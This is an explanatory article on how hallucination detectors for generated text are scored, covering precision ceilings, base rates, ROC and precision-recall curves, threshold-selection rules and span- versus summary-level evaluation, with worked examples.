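# Precision limits of factuality detectors for generated text, and the difference between span-level and summary-level scores

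## What factuality detectors do and how they are scored

A factuality detector is a program that checks machine-written text for factual errors. It usually takes in the text together with a source, such as the news article behind a summary or the passages that a search engine returned for a question. It either outputs a number that rises with the likelihood of an error or marks the words that may be wrong. Language models produce fluent text whether or not the facts in it are right. Researchers call these factual errors hallucinations, so most work on these detectors is called hallucination detection.

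Developers use detectors to block bad answers, cut or rewrite bad phrases, choose among several drafts, and decide which outputs a person should read. All of these uses work better when the detector has high precision, meaning that most of what it flags is wrong. For many detectors, flagging only the highest-scoring items doesn't produce high precision. A detector can also do well when scored on its verdicts about whole summaries and badly when scored on the words it marked, or the reverse. This difference, like the limit on precision, depends on exactly what researchers count.

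For *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), human annotators marked the errors in nearly 18,000 responses that six language models wrote from source material. One response explains how to prepare for an ultrasound. The source passage gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the best time for a 3D scan, and weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures. The response gives weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures, and the annotators marked that phrase. A good detector should mark it too, or at least flag the response.

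### Unsupported and false

The ultrasound phrase contradicts its source, but the annotators also marked phrases that only add details their sources don't mention, such as a local officer's name and a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. These could well be true. Niu and colleagues still count them as errors because language models so often get such details wrong, but they add an extra label ("implicit true") so that anyone with a looser standard can leave them out.

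A statement is unsupported if the given source does not back it, and false if it is contrary to the facts. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a summary that is accurate but inconsistent with its article because it adds correct background information. A summary that repeats a mistake in its article is consistent but inaccurate. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of detection benchmarks, allows for both combinations and also distinguishes statements that the evidence contradicts from those it leaves undetermined.

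Most tests on summaries check only whether the source supports the summary. *TRUE* (2022), which put eleven datasets into a common format, defends that choice because judgements of real-world truth vary with the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs. That seems right, but it means a true sentence can count as an error if the source doesn't support it, and a detector that accepts the sentence loses credit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) instead defines a hallucination as any nonfactual content, so the word means something different there.

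### The units of judgement

Detectors also differ in the size of the unit they judge. The smallest unit is the token, the word or piece of a word that language models process. A span is a run of neighbouring words or characters, like the ultrasound phrase. The larger units are the claim, the sentence and the whole text.

Claims are not marked in a text, so someone has to split the text into them. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a sentence from an interview summary, which says that some airlines blame weather and labour trouble as things they can't control, while experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims, because it gives the airlines' and the experts' positions on both weather and labour. In the interview, the expert concedes the point about weather and disputes only labour, so the claim that experts disagree about weather is unsupported. In one dataset that *MiniCheck*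 cites, biographies of 110 to 150 words break into 26 to 41 claims each. The number of claims to be scored depends on how the text is split, which is why Belikova and Rykov warn against treating scores from different splitting methods as interchangeable.

Flagged words are easy to convert into a verdict on the whole text, because a text with any flagged word counts as flagged. The reverse takes further work, because a verdict on the whole text doesn't show where the error is. Some errors also have no specific location. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of answers that models wrote from the output of software tools, includes answers that omit something the user asked for. Such an answer has no wrong words to mark, so only a verdict on the whole text can catch the omission.

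### Five families of detector

Entailment models were developed for an older language-processing task, deciding whether one passage supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Laban and colleagues run such a model on every pair of source and summary sentences, keep the highest support score for each summary sentence, and average those scores. In their example, the sentences of a three-sentence summary score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for a mean of 0.67. When they gave a model the whole article and the whole summary at once, it returned 0.91 despite the bad third sentence.

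Question-answering metrics check whether a text and its source give the same answers to questions about the text. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) introduced one version, in which one model generates questions about the summary, a second model answers them from the summary and again from the source, and the program compares the answers. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a close variant with a summary that says the Knicks beat the Bucks. When the question is whom the Knicks beat, the answering model finds "the Rockets" in the source, and the overlap score is only 0.20 because the answers don't match. The score for a text is the average over its questions.

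Fine-tuned span taggers learn from texts with marked errors. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a small model that reads the source, the question and the answer, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being an error. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 form a span. Other taggers, such as the Llama-2 model that Niu and colleagues trained on their own corpus, write out the erroneous phrases instead of giving probabilities.

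Prompted judges are general-purpose language models instructed to look for errors, with no further training needed. Their output depends on the prompt. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses one judge that answers yes or no and another that rates the same inputs from 0 to 100. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits a response into claims, and the score is the share of claims without support.

The last family of detectors uses the model that generated the text. The simplest methods measure how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible tokens at each step. Semantic entropy, which *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses alongside them, measures uncertainty about meaning and needs several sampled answers. Other methods train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. Others compare those activations with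 and without the retrieved documents, as *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) does for each token. According to a survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), methods that rely on token probabilities tend to flag too much, while methods that check for agreement between samples miss any error that the model repeats with confidence.

### A worked example

Suppose a local paper prints this in May 2026:

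> The town of Eastmere closed its swing bridge on 3 May after engineers found cracks in two steel beams. Repairs will take six weeks and cost £400,000. Until then, buses will use the ring road. The bridge opened in 1931.

A language model summarises it in six sentences, and a detector gives each sentence an error score between 0 and 1.

| | Summary sentence | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eastmere has closed its swing bridge. | correct | 0.05 |
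| 2 | Engineers found cracks in two beams. | correct | 0.10 |
| 3 | Repairs will take six months. | error | 0.75 |
| 4 | The work will cost £400,000. | correct | 0.20 |
| 5 | The bridge is more than ninety years old. | correct | 0.85 |
| 6 | The mayor has apologised to commuters. | error | 0.45 |

Sentence 3 contradicts the article. Sentence 6 may be true, but the article doesn't support it. Sentence 5 is correct, but a reader has to subtract 1931 from 2026 to confirm it. The detector gives sentence 5 the highest score.

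The detector flags every sentence that scores above a threshold. A flagged sentence is a true positive (TP) if it contains an error and a false positive (FP) if it is correct. An unflagged sentence is a false negative (FN) if it contains an error and a true negative (TN) if it is correct. Errors are the positive class throughout. Some papers, including *MiniCheck* and the work of Laban and colleagues, treat supported text as the positive class instead, so their numbers have to be converted. For example, a support score of 0.3 becomes an error score of 0.7.

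Four ratios follow.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low.

| Threshold | Flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Verdict on the summary |
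|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 1/4 | 0.80 | contains an error |
| 0.6 | 3, 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | contains an error |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0/1 | 0/2 | 1/4 | 0 | contains an error |

Raising the threshold makes this detector less precise, because the one false alarm scores higher than both errors. Its precision ceiling, the highest precision it reaches at any threshold, is 2/3 on these data.

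The last column combines the six sentence scores into one verdict by flagging the summary if any sentence is flagged. Ivanov and colleagues apply the same rule to marked spans. The verdict is correct at all three thresholds, but at 0.8 it is correct by luck, since the detector misses both errors and flags only the age of the bridge. Averaging the six scores instead gives 0.40, which would flag the summary only at the lowest threshold. Each summary gives one outcome, here a true positive, so calculating summary-level precision and recall requires a collection of summaries.

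The base rate is the share of items that are errors, here two sentences in six. A detector that flags everything would have precision equal to the base rate, perfect recall, and an F1 of 0.50 on this summary, which is no worse than the real detector's F1 at a threshold of 0.6. Base rates depend heavily on the unit being counted. About 30% of the news summaries that Niu and colleagues collected contain an error. Huang and Lane (2026) put the share of wrong words in the test portion of those summaries at 3% in *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark that pools several span-labelled datasets.

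Span-level scores use the same ratios on smaller items. *SOPO* (2026) treats the labelled spans and the predicted spans as sets of character positions. Precision is the overlap divided by the size of the predicted set, and recall is the overlap divided by the size of the labelled set. If annotators marked "six months" in sentence 3 and a tagger marked "will take six months", the overlap is 10 of the 20 predicted characters, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1.

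### Curves and single points

A detector's recall and false positive rate at one threshold make up its operating point. Lowering the threshold from its highest value to its lowest traces a curve through all the operating points. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. For the Eastmere summary, precision runs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/3 as the detector flags one more sentence at a time. The ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, because recall is calculated only from the errors and the false positive rate only from the correct items. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it changes with the base rate.

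Papers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item, with ties counting half. The Eastmere detector scores the error higher in six of its eight pairs of an error and a correct sentence, so its AUROC is 0.75. That looks respectable, even though the detector gives its highest score to a correct sentence.

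The area under the curve can hide differences that matter when people can review only a few outputs. Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove in *Auditing the Judge* that, at a given base rate, the area depends only on recall averaged over every possible review budget, so performance when reviewing 80% of the outputs counts as much as performance when reviewing 5%. They compared a judge model's own probability of "yes, correct" with a probe on the same model's activations. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, the two areas were too close to establish a difference, but the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when only 5% of the answers could be reviewed.

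A detector must give graded scores to produce a curve. Entailment models, question-answering metrics, uncertainty measures and probes do this, as do taggers that give a probability for each token. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) found that its tagger's probabilities tended to be too low, and that moving the threshold below the default of 0.5 improved overlap with the labelled spans. A judge that answers yes or no gives only one operating point, as does a model that writes out the wrong phrases. Huang and Lane report F1 rather than areas under curves because several of the systems they test return spans without comparable scores. A stricter prompt may produce another point, but there is no threshold to adjust to reach the points in between.

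Some of these detectors have an adjustable threshold that their output doesn't show. A judge model assigns a probability to the token "yes" before printing it, and Gulati and Wunder rank answers by that probability rather than by the printed word. *HIVE* (2026) uses a similar method with a verifier that prints 0 or 1. This method requires access to token probabilities. A rating from 0 to 100 gives a curve without that access. A share of unsupported claims does too, but the curve is coarse because a response with four claims can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A bare list of phrases has no threshold to raise, so the user has to accept the precision that the prompt produces.

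## Why raising the threshold may not buy precision: the probability theory

Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms makes it miss more errors, and doesn't always make its remaining flags more reliable. Some detectors become more precise as the threshold rises. Others stop improving long before they reach a useful precision, and a few, like the one in the Eastmere example, get worse. The outcome depends on how common errors are and on how much the scores of errors and correct items overlap at the top of the scale.

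### The precision formula

Suppose a detector scores N items, and a share π of them are errors. That makes πN errors and (1 − π)N correct items. With recall r and false positive rate f, the detector flags rπN of the errors and f(1 − π)N of the correct items. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, gets the same formula from Bayes' rule. It is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a precision of 90% means odds of 9, or nine real errors for every false alarm. Dividing the flagged errors by the flagged correct items gives

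odds of precision = odds of π × r/f

The odds that a flagged item is an error equal the base-rate odds multiplied by r/f. A detector that picks items at random flags errors and correct items at the same rate, so r/f is 1 and precision equals the base rate.

With a base rate of 4% and a target precision of 90%, the starting odds are 4/96, or 1/24, and the target odds are 9, so r/f must be 9 × 24 = 216. To catch half of the errors, the detector can have a false positive rate of at most 0.5/216, about 0.23%. In a batch of 10,000 sentences, it would catch 200 of the 400 errors and could flag no more than 22 of the 9,600 correct sentences. At the same recall, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 96 false alarms and a precision of 68%.

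The required ratio depends heavily on the unit being scored. In the news summaries of Niu and colleagues, the base rates are about 30% per summary and 3% per word, so 90% precision requires an r/f of 21 on whole summaries and 291 on words. Base rates are even lower in citation checking. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation verifiers, GPT-5.1 has a precision of only 4.0% at a base rate of 2%.

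A published precision can also be converted to a different base rate without knowing r or f. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) does this by holding recall fixed and rescaling precision. The new odds of precision equal the published odds multiplied by the new odds of π and divided by the old odds of π. For example, a detector with 80% precision on a test set where half the items are errors has precision odds of 4. At a base rate of 4%, the odds of π fall from 1 to 1/24, so the precision odds fall to 4/24, a precision of 14%. Williams checked the method on simulated data, using a test with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative items to predict the precision-recall curve for 500 positive and 5,000 negative items. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve. The conversion assumes that errors and correct items keep the same score distributions in the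 new data.

### The precision ceiling

Moving the threshold changes r and f but leaves the base rate alone. Precision goes up exactly when r/f goes up, so the highest precision on given data comes at the threshold with the largest r/f:

odds of the precision ceiling = odds of π × (largest r/f over all thresholds)

On an ROC curve, r/f is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the operating point, so precision is highest where this line is steepest. The slope does not depend on the base rate, so the most precise threshold is the same at every base rate, although the precision there can be very different. For the Eastmere detector, the largest r/f is 4. Multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 4 by 4 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is the precision ceiling of 2/3.

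Raising the threshold removes the flags with scores between the old and new thresholds. Precision improves only if errors make up a smaller share of the removed flags than of the flags that remain. If the share of errors rises steadily with the score, every increase in the threshold improves precision. Some increases do not improve the Eastmere detector's precision, because the last flag left as the threshold rises is a correct sentence.

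Precision at the strictest thresholds depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among errors than among correct items. Sameni shows that as the threshold rises without limit, precision approaches the share of errors among the items with the highest scores, a share that can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Two models of the scores

In the first model, the scores of correct sentences follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 0, and the scores of errors follow one centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The detector is good by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.92. At a base rate of 4%, it gives these results.

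| Recall | False positive rate | r/f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 22 | 48% |
| 25% | 0.37% | 67 | 74% |
| 10% | 0.052% | 194 | 89% |
| 1% | 0.00076% | about 1,300 | 98% |

The likelihood ratio grows without limit as scores rise, so raising the threshold can bring precision as close to 100% as the user likes, but recall falls towards zero. With a weaker detector, recall can fall too low to be useful. If the centres of the curves are only one standard deviation apart, for an AUROC of 0.76, a precision of 90% requires a threshold so strict that the detector catches about one error in 750,000.

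Gaining precision by giving up recall also depends on the equal spreads. Suppose the centres are again 2 apart but the scores of correct sentences have a standard deviation of 1.5, so more of them score high. The AUROC is still 0.87, but r/f peaks at about 7, where recall is 13%. This limits precision to 23% at a base rate of 4%. Raising the threshold beyond that point lowers precision, and at a threshold of 6 the flags are no better than random picks.

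In the second model, a fraction q of correct statements score exactly like errors, and all other correct statements score low. Any threshold above the low group catches a share r of the errors and the same share of these look-alikes. So f = qr, r/f = 1/q, and precision never exceeds

π / (π + (1 − π)q)

With π = q = 0.1, precision is 0.1/0.19, or 53%. Among 1,000 statements there are 100 errors and 90 look-alikes. A threshold that drops half of the errors also drops half of the look-alikes, leaving 50 and 45, so precision stays at 53%.

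The second model has an AUROC of 1 − q/2, which is 0.95 for q = 0.1. This is higher than the first detector's 0.92, but at a base rate of 4% the second model's precision cannot exceed 29%, while the first detector reaches 89% precision at 10% recall. The second model could reach 90% precision at that base rate only if fewer than one in 200 correct statements were look-alikes.

Correct statements that take arithmetic or background knowledge to confirm, like the age of the Eastmere bridge, may look like errors to the detector. Real errors that annotators labelled as correct lower measured precision in the same way. No threshold removes them, and to distinguish the correct statements from errors, the detector needs more information, such as the result of the subtraction.

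### A published detector at two base rates

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) describe one detector's scores in enough detail for us to try the formula on them. They used fifty multiple-choice science questions to compute the average difference between a language model's hidden states (its internal activations) for right and wrong answers. The detector scores a new answer by how far its hidden state lies along the direction of this difference. Low scores suggest an error, so a stricter threshold here is a lower one.

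The test scored each answer option separately for 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, giving 1,999 answers, 1,499 of them wrong. The AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for a score based on the model's own probability for the answer. Armstrong and colleagues summarise the scores with two normal curves, one for right answers (mean 0.0255, standard deviation 0.0478) and one for wrong answers (mean −0.0084, standard deviation 0.0483).

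At a threshold of 0, these curves give a recall of 56.9% and a false positive rate of 29.7%, so r/f is only 1.9. Precision is still 85% but, as Armstrong and colleagues note, this is because wrong answers outnumber right ones three to one. Flagging every answer would give 75% precision. If only one answer in twenty were wrong, precision at the same threshold would be about 9%.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 75% are wrong | Precision if 5% are wrong |
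|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.9% | 29.7% | 85% | 9% |
| −0.05 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 91% | 15% |
| −0.10 | 2.9% | 0.43% | 95% | 26% |
| −0.17 | 0.041% | 0.0022% | 98% | 50% |

At the lower base rate, where 5% of answers are wrong, precision passes 50% only when r/f exceeds 19, which happens at a threshold near −0.17. At that threshold, the detector catches about one in 2,400 wrong answers. In roughly every 49,000 answers, it would flag one wrong answer and one right answer.

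Even that estimate is shaky, because it relies on the far tails of the fitted curves. The two standard deviations differ by about 1%, and if they were equal, recall at 50% precision would be about one in 6,000 instead. The fitted curves imply an AUROC of 0.691, close to the measured 0.693, but this mostly confirms that they fit well in the middle. Fewer than one of the 1,499 wrong answers should fall below −0.17, so the test can't show whether the curves are accurate in that range.

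Base rates vary this much in practice. *HalluScan* found that compact models gave wrong answers to 2.5% of ARC-Challenge questions and 93% of TruthfulQA questions, which are built around common misconceptions. With r and f unchanged, the operating point at 0 would have a precision of 5% in the first case and 96% in the second. But r and f would probably change. Armstrong and colleagues found that in most of their models the directions for different kinds of question were nearly unrelated. Choosing sentence endings with the direction from science questions was 11 to 27 percentage points less accurate than choosing them with the model's own probabilities. So converting precision to a new base rate is much safer within one kind of text than across several.

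### What ROC and precision-recall curves show

The ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, so both precision columns in the last table come from the same curve. A reader who saw only that curve couldn't tell whether precision was 85% or 9%.

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that, for any fixed dataset, ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same operating points, and that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, the same holds for their precision-recall curves. When the curves cross, the detector with the larger area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can have the smaller area under the precision-recall curve. In the paper's example, with 20 positive and 2,000 negative items, one ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and a precision-recall area of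 0.038. The first ranking has the larger precision-recall area because it puts over half of the positives near the top.

A simulation in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) includes two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.8. The first spreads the scores of correct items evenly between 0 and 1 and bunches the scores of errors towards 1. The second spreads the scores of errors evenly and bunches those of correct items towards 0. At 50% recall, the first detector has a false positive rate of 16%. Its precision is then about 75% with equal numbers of errors and correct items, and about 24% with ten correct items per error.

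The precision ceilings can be calculated exactly from the distributions used in the simulation. For the first detector, r/f at threshold t is 1 + t + t² + t³, which stays below 4. With ten correct items per error, its precision therefore stays below 4/14, or about 29%. For the second, r/f is 1/(1 − t)³, which has no upper limit as t approaches 1, and precision is already 86% at a recall of 25%. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.8, so a user could not tell from that score which one can be made precise.

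The same thing happens with real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five gene-search programs on data where fewer than 1% of the candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.054, about half that of a program with an AUROC of 0.772. For factual errors, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on hidden states to find the first token of each wrong span. These tokens made up 2.4% of their main test set. Their simplest classifier had an AUROC of 0.900, but its precision was 32% at a recall of 39%. By the formula, its false positive rate was only about 2%, but false alarms still outnumbered the errors it caught by about two to one. AUROC is still a common headline score, and the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses it as the primary metric for 16 detection methods.

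The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) isn't always a better measure than AUROC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that both areas come from averaging the false positive rate over thresholds set at the scores of the errors. AUROC weights those thresholds equally. AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of items flagged at that threshold, so false alarms with very high scores count the most. AUPRC therefore suits a user who acts on only the top few flags, but it is much less suitable for one who needs to avoid missing errors, however rare the errors are. The paper also shows that selecting detectors by AUPRC can favour groups of items with higher base rates. In one simulation, selecting this way worsened the ranking within the group that had fewer positives.

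Precision-recall areas are also hard to compare across datasets. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, point out that precision at recall r cannot fall below πr/(1 − π + πr), its value when the detector also flags every correct item. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, for example, a precision of 20% at 60% recall would take 240 false alarms, but there are only 200 negatives. Even the worst possible ranking therefore has an area above zero, about 0.005 at a base rate π of 1% and 0.31 at 50%. A random ranking has an area equal to the base rate. For the news summaries of Niu and colleagues, that is about 0.30 when the items are summaries and 0.03 when they are words, so an area of 0.35 would be barely better than chance for summaries but much better than chance for words.

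### Tied scores and small numbers of flags

A threshold can't separate items with the same score. Suppose the first normal-curve detector reported every score above 2 as exactly 2. Its strictest threshold would then flag the whole top group, with 50% recall and 48% precision, and it couldn't achieve the higher precisions in its table. A judge that rates text from 0 to 100 has the same problem if it gives the top rating to too many sentences.

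Ties can also make a plotted curve misleading. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe three ways to draw an ROC curve through a tied group: count its errors first, count its correct items first, or take the average. Counting the errors first draws operating points that no threshold can produce. If the tied group has the highest score, the corresponding precision-recall curve starts at 100% precision, but a user who picks at random from that group can expect only the group's overall precision, however few items they pick.

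Joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with a straight line causes a similar error. Davis and Goadrich give the example of a detector whose only known operating point is 2% recall and 100% precision, on data with 433 positive and 56,164 negative items. Correct interpolation gives an area under the curve of 0.031, while straight lines give 0.50. This error is especially likely for detectors that output only yes or no, since most of their curve is interpolated.

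Strict thresholds may also leave too few flags to measure precision. In two experiments by Gupta and Buscaldi, a detector had a precision of 1.00, with recalls of 0.02 and 0.05. The test set contained 57 error-opening tokens, so these results rest on one and three correct flags. A detector with a true precision of only 37% would get three out of three right 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, it takes 29 correct flags in a row to show that precision is above 90%. At 1% recall, that would require about 2,900 labelled errors, or about 72,500 labelled sentences at a base rate of 4%.

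A measured precision ceiling is particularly likely to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy estimates. If the top-scoring item is an error, the measured ceiling is 100%. On data where 30% of items are errors, a detector that assigned scores at random would reach that ceiling three times in ten. Boyd and colleagues mention the high variance of precision at low recall as one reason researchers often calculate the area under the precision-recall curve only above some minimum recall. Choosing the threshold that performs best on the test data introduces the same upward bias, so Davis and Goadrich select thresholds on separate tuning data before they measure performance on the test set.

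## How thresholds are chosen and what each choice does to precision

A published precision is usually measured at one threshold, and researchers choose that threshold by different rules. The table compares six rules for the first normal-curve detector from the previous section (AUROC 0.92) at a base rate of 4%. The second column gives the chance that an item scoring exactly at the threshold is an error.

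| Rule | Chance of error at the threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best balanced accuracy | 4% | 18% | 84% |
| Recall of 80% | 5% | 21% | 80% |
| Best F1 | 24% | 49% | 49% |
| Probability of error above 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 28% |
| Precision of at least 90% | 82% | 90% | 9% |
| Cost rule, false alarm nine times as costly as a miss | 90% | 94% | 5% |

The same detector has a precision of 18% under one common rule and 94% under another.

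### The cost rule and the fixed 0.5

Suppose an item has a probability p of being an error, a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed error costs c_FN. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which also minimises the total number of mistakes. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. Every flagged item then has at least a 90% chance of being an error, so expected precision is at least 90%, although the detector may flag very little or nothing.

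All of this requires calibrated scores, meaning that among items with a score of 0.7, 70% really are errors. Many detectors are poorly calibrated. *HalluScan* includes a self-consistency detector, which measures how much five sampled answers disagree. Most of its scores fell between 0.05 and 0.20, a range where 39% to 69% of the answers were wrong. The highest-scoring eighth of the answers had a mean score of only 0.43, yet 73% of them were wrong, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss most of these errors. The entailment detector had the opposite problem, with 74% of its scores above 0.9 whether the answers were right or wrong.

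Developers can recalibrate a detector by mapping its scores to the error rates observed on labelled data. A threshold of 0.5 then flags items with an estimated error probability of at least 50%. Recalibration normally leaves the ranking of the items unchanged, so the precision ceiling stays the same. Good calibration also doesn't make a detector useful. The best-calibrated method in *HalluScan* had an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing.

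### The best F1

F1 equals twice the number of errors caught, divided by the number of flags plus the number of errors. Flagging one more item with probability p of being an error adds, on average, 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2p is larger than the current F1. The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove this for calibrated probabilities in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. For uncalibrated scores, they prove that the best rule flags an item when the odds of an error at its score are at least TP / (TP + FP + FN), calculated at the best threshold.

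For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. If the best achievable F1 is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, and the detector flags items with as little as a 25% chance of being errors. At that score, there are on average three false alarms for every real error. Overall precision is higher because most flags score above the threshold, but it could be as low as one in three if recall is perfect.

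The cost rule would give the same threshold of 0.25 if a missed error were considered three times as bad as a false alarm. With a best F1 of 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.1 and the implied ratio rises to nine to one. A weaker detector therefore gets a lower threshold and flags items that are less likely to be errors, the opposite of what someone worried about false alarms would want.

Lipton and colleagues found an extreme case when they tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853 and tuned a threshold for each term. Their features were almost useless for predicting the term "Platypus". Its best F1 was about 0.0005 and its threshold was about 0.0002. The system applied several rare terms like it to more than a third of the test articles.

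The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the rest of the data. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. This threshold flags the item if every other item is less likely to be positive. If the others all have a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the item is not flagged.

### The F1 of flagging everything

Flagging every item gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so the F1 is

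2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

Lipton and colleagues prove that a detector with no information can't get a higher expected F1 than it would by flagging every item. That score is the baseline for any reported F1, and it varies a lot. For the news summaries of Niu and colleagues, it is 0.46 when the items are summaries and 0.06 when they are words. On a test set where half of the items are errors, it is 0.67.

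Tuning a threshold on real data can miss this optimum. Lipton and colleagues simulated scores with no information, using a million labelled items per run. Flagging everything was always the best choice, but at very low base rates the tuned thresholds often flagged almost nothing, because one or two positives happened to rank at the top and gave a higher F1 on the tuning data.

### Balanced accuracy in summarization benchmarks

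Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct items that the detector leaves unflagged. For calibrated scores, it is highest when the detector flags only the items whose chance of being an error is above the base rate, and all of them. At a base rate of 4%, one missed error then counts as much as 24 false alarms.

Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of inconsistent summaries in their six datasets ranges from 9% to 93%. This measure makes scores easier to compare across such datasets, but it does not show precision. SummaC-Conv, the trained version of their entailment detector, had a balanced accuracy of 81.7% on the dataset with the lowest share of inconsistent summaries and 62.7% on the one with the highest. If it was equally accurate on inconsistent and consistent summaries, its precision was about 32% on the first dataset and 96% on the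 second.

Evaluators with similar balanced accuracies can flag different items. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared two evaluators whose balanced accuracies averaged 77.4% and 76.2% over 14 datasets. On five of the datasets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the items that at least one of them flagged. Agreement was lower where unsupported text was rare.

Laban and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each dataset on validation data. *MiniCheck* instead used the midpoint of each detector's score range, usually 0.5, for all ten datasets in its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, on the grounds that users want a checker that works on new tasks without tuning. It also reports results with per-dataset thresholds, so readers can see how much performance is lost with a fixed threshold. In the table below, AlignScore is an earlier detector trained on 4.7 million examples, and MiniCheck-FT5 is the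 best model introduced in *MiniCheck*.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, tuned per dataset | Balanced accuracy, fixed midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| QAFactEval | 69.4% | 66.5% |
| AlignScore | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.1% | 74.7% |

Without a tuned threshold, SummaC-Conv drops from just behind AlignScore to well below QAFactEval. On summaries from XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, it falls from 69.7% to 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A leaderboard with tuned thresholds would have made it look like a good choice for someone with no labelled data for tuning.

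*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) found that the best support threshold for every detector it tuned was higher on CNN and Daily Mail summaries than on XSum summaries. The paper's explanation is that XSum summaries reword their articles heavily, so detectors give even the correct ones low support scores. CNN and Daily Mail summaries stay closer to the source, so small departures can signal an error. A threshold that suits CNN and Daily Mail summaries would therefore flag many correct XSum summaries.

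The AggreFact benchmark compares separate thresholds with a single one per detector. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries from the newest models in the benchmark, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% with separate thresholds to 61.0% with a single one, while QuestEval, a question-answering metric, rose from 63.7% to 70.2% and ranked first. The threshold can't explain all of this, because a ChatGPT judge that answers yes or no, and so has no threshold, also fell from 66.2% to 56.3%. The separate-threshold results are averaged over several small datasets, which probably accounts for some of the movement.

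### Precision at a fixed recall

A hospital might decide that it must catch 90% of errors and accept whatever precision results. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, report precision this way for four language models answering medical questions. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer would be wrong, using the model's activations just after it had read the question. Each prediction applies to a whole answer. Each model answered about 21,000 questions, most from medical exams and the rest from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

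| | BioMistral | Meditron | PMC-LLaMA | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45% | 56% | 57% | 21% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Precision at 50% recall | 72% | 76% | 76% | 58% |
| Precision at 70% recall | 68% | 75% | 75% | 51% |
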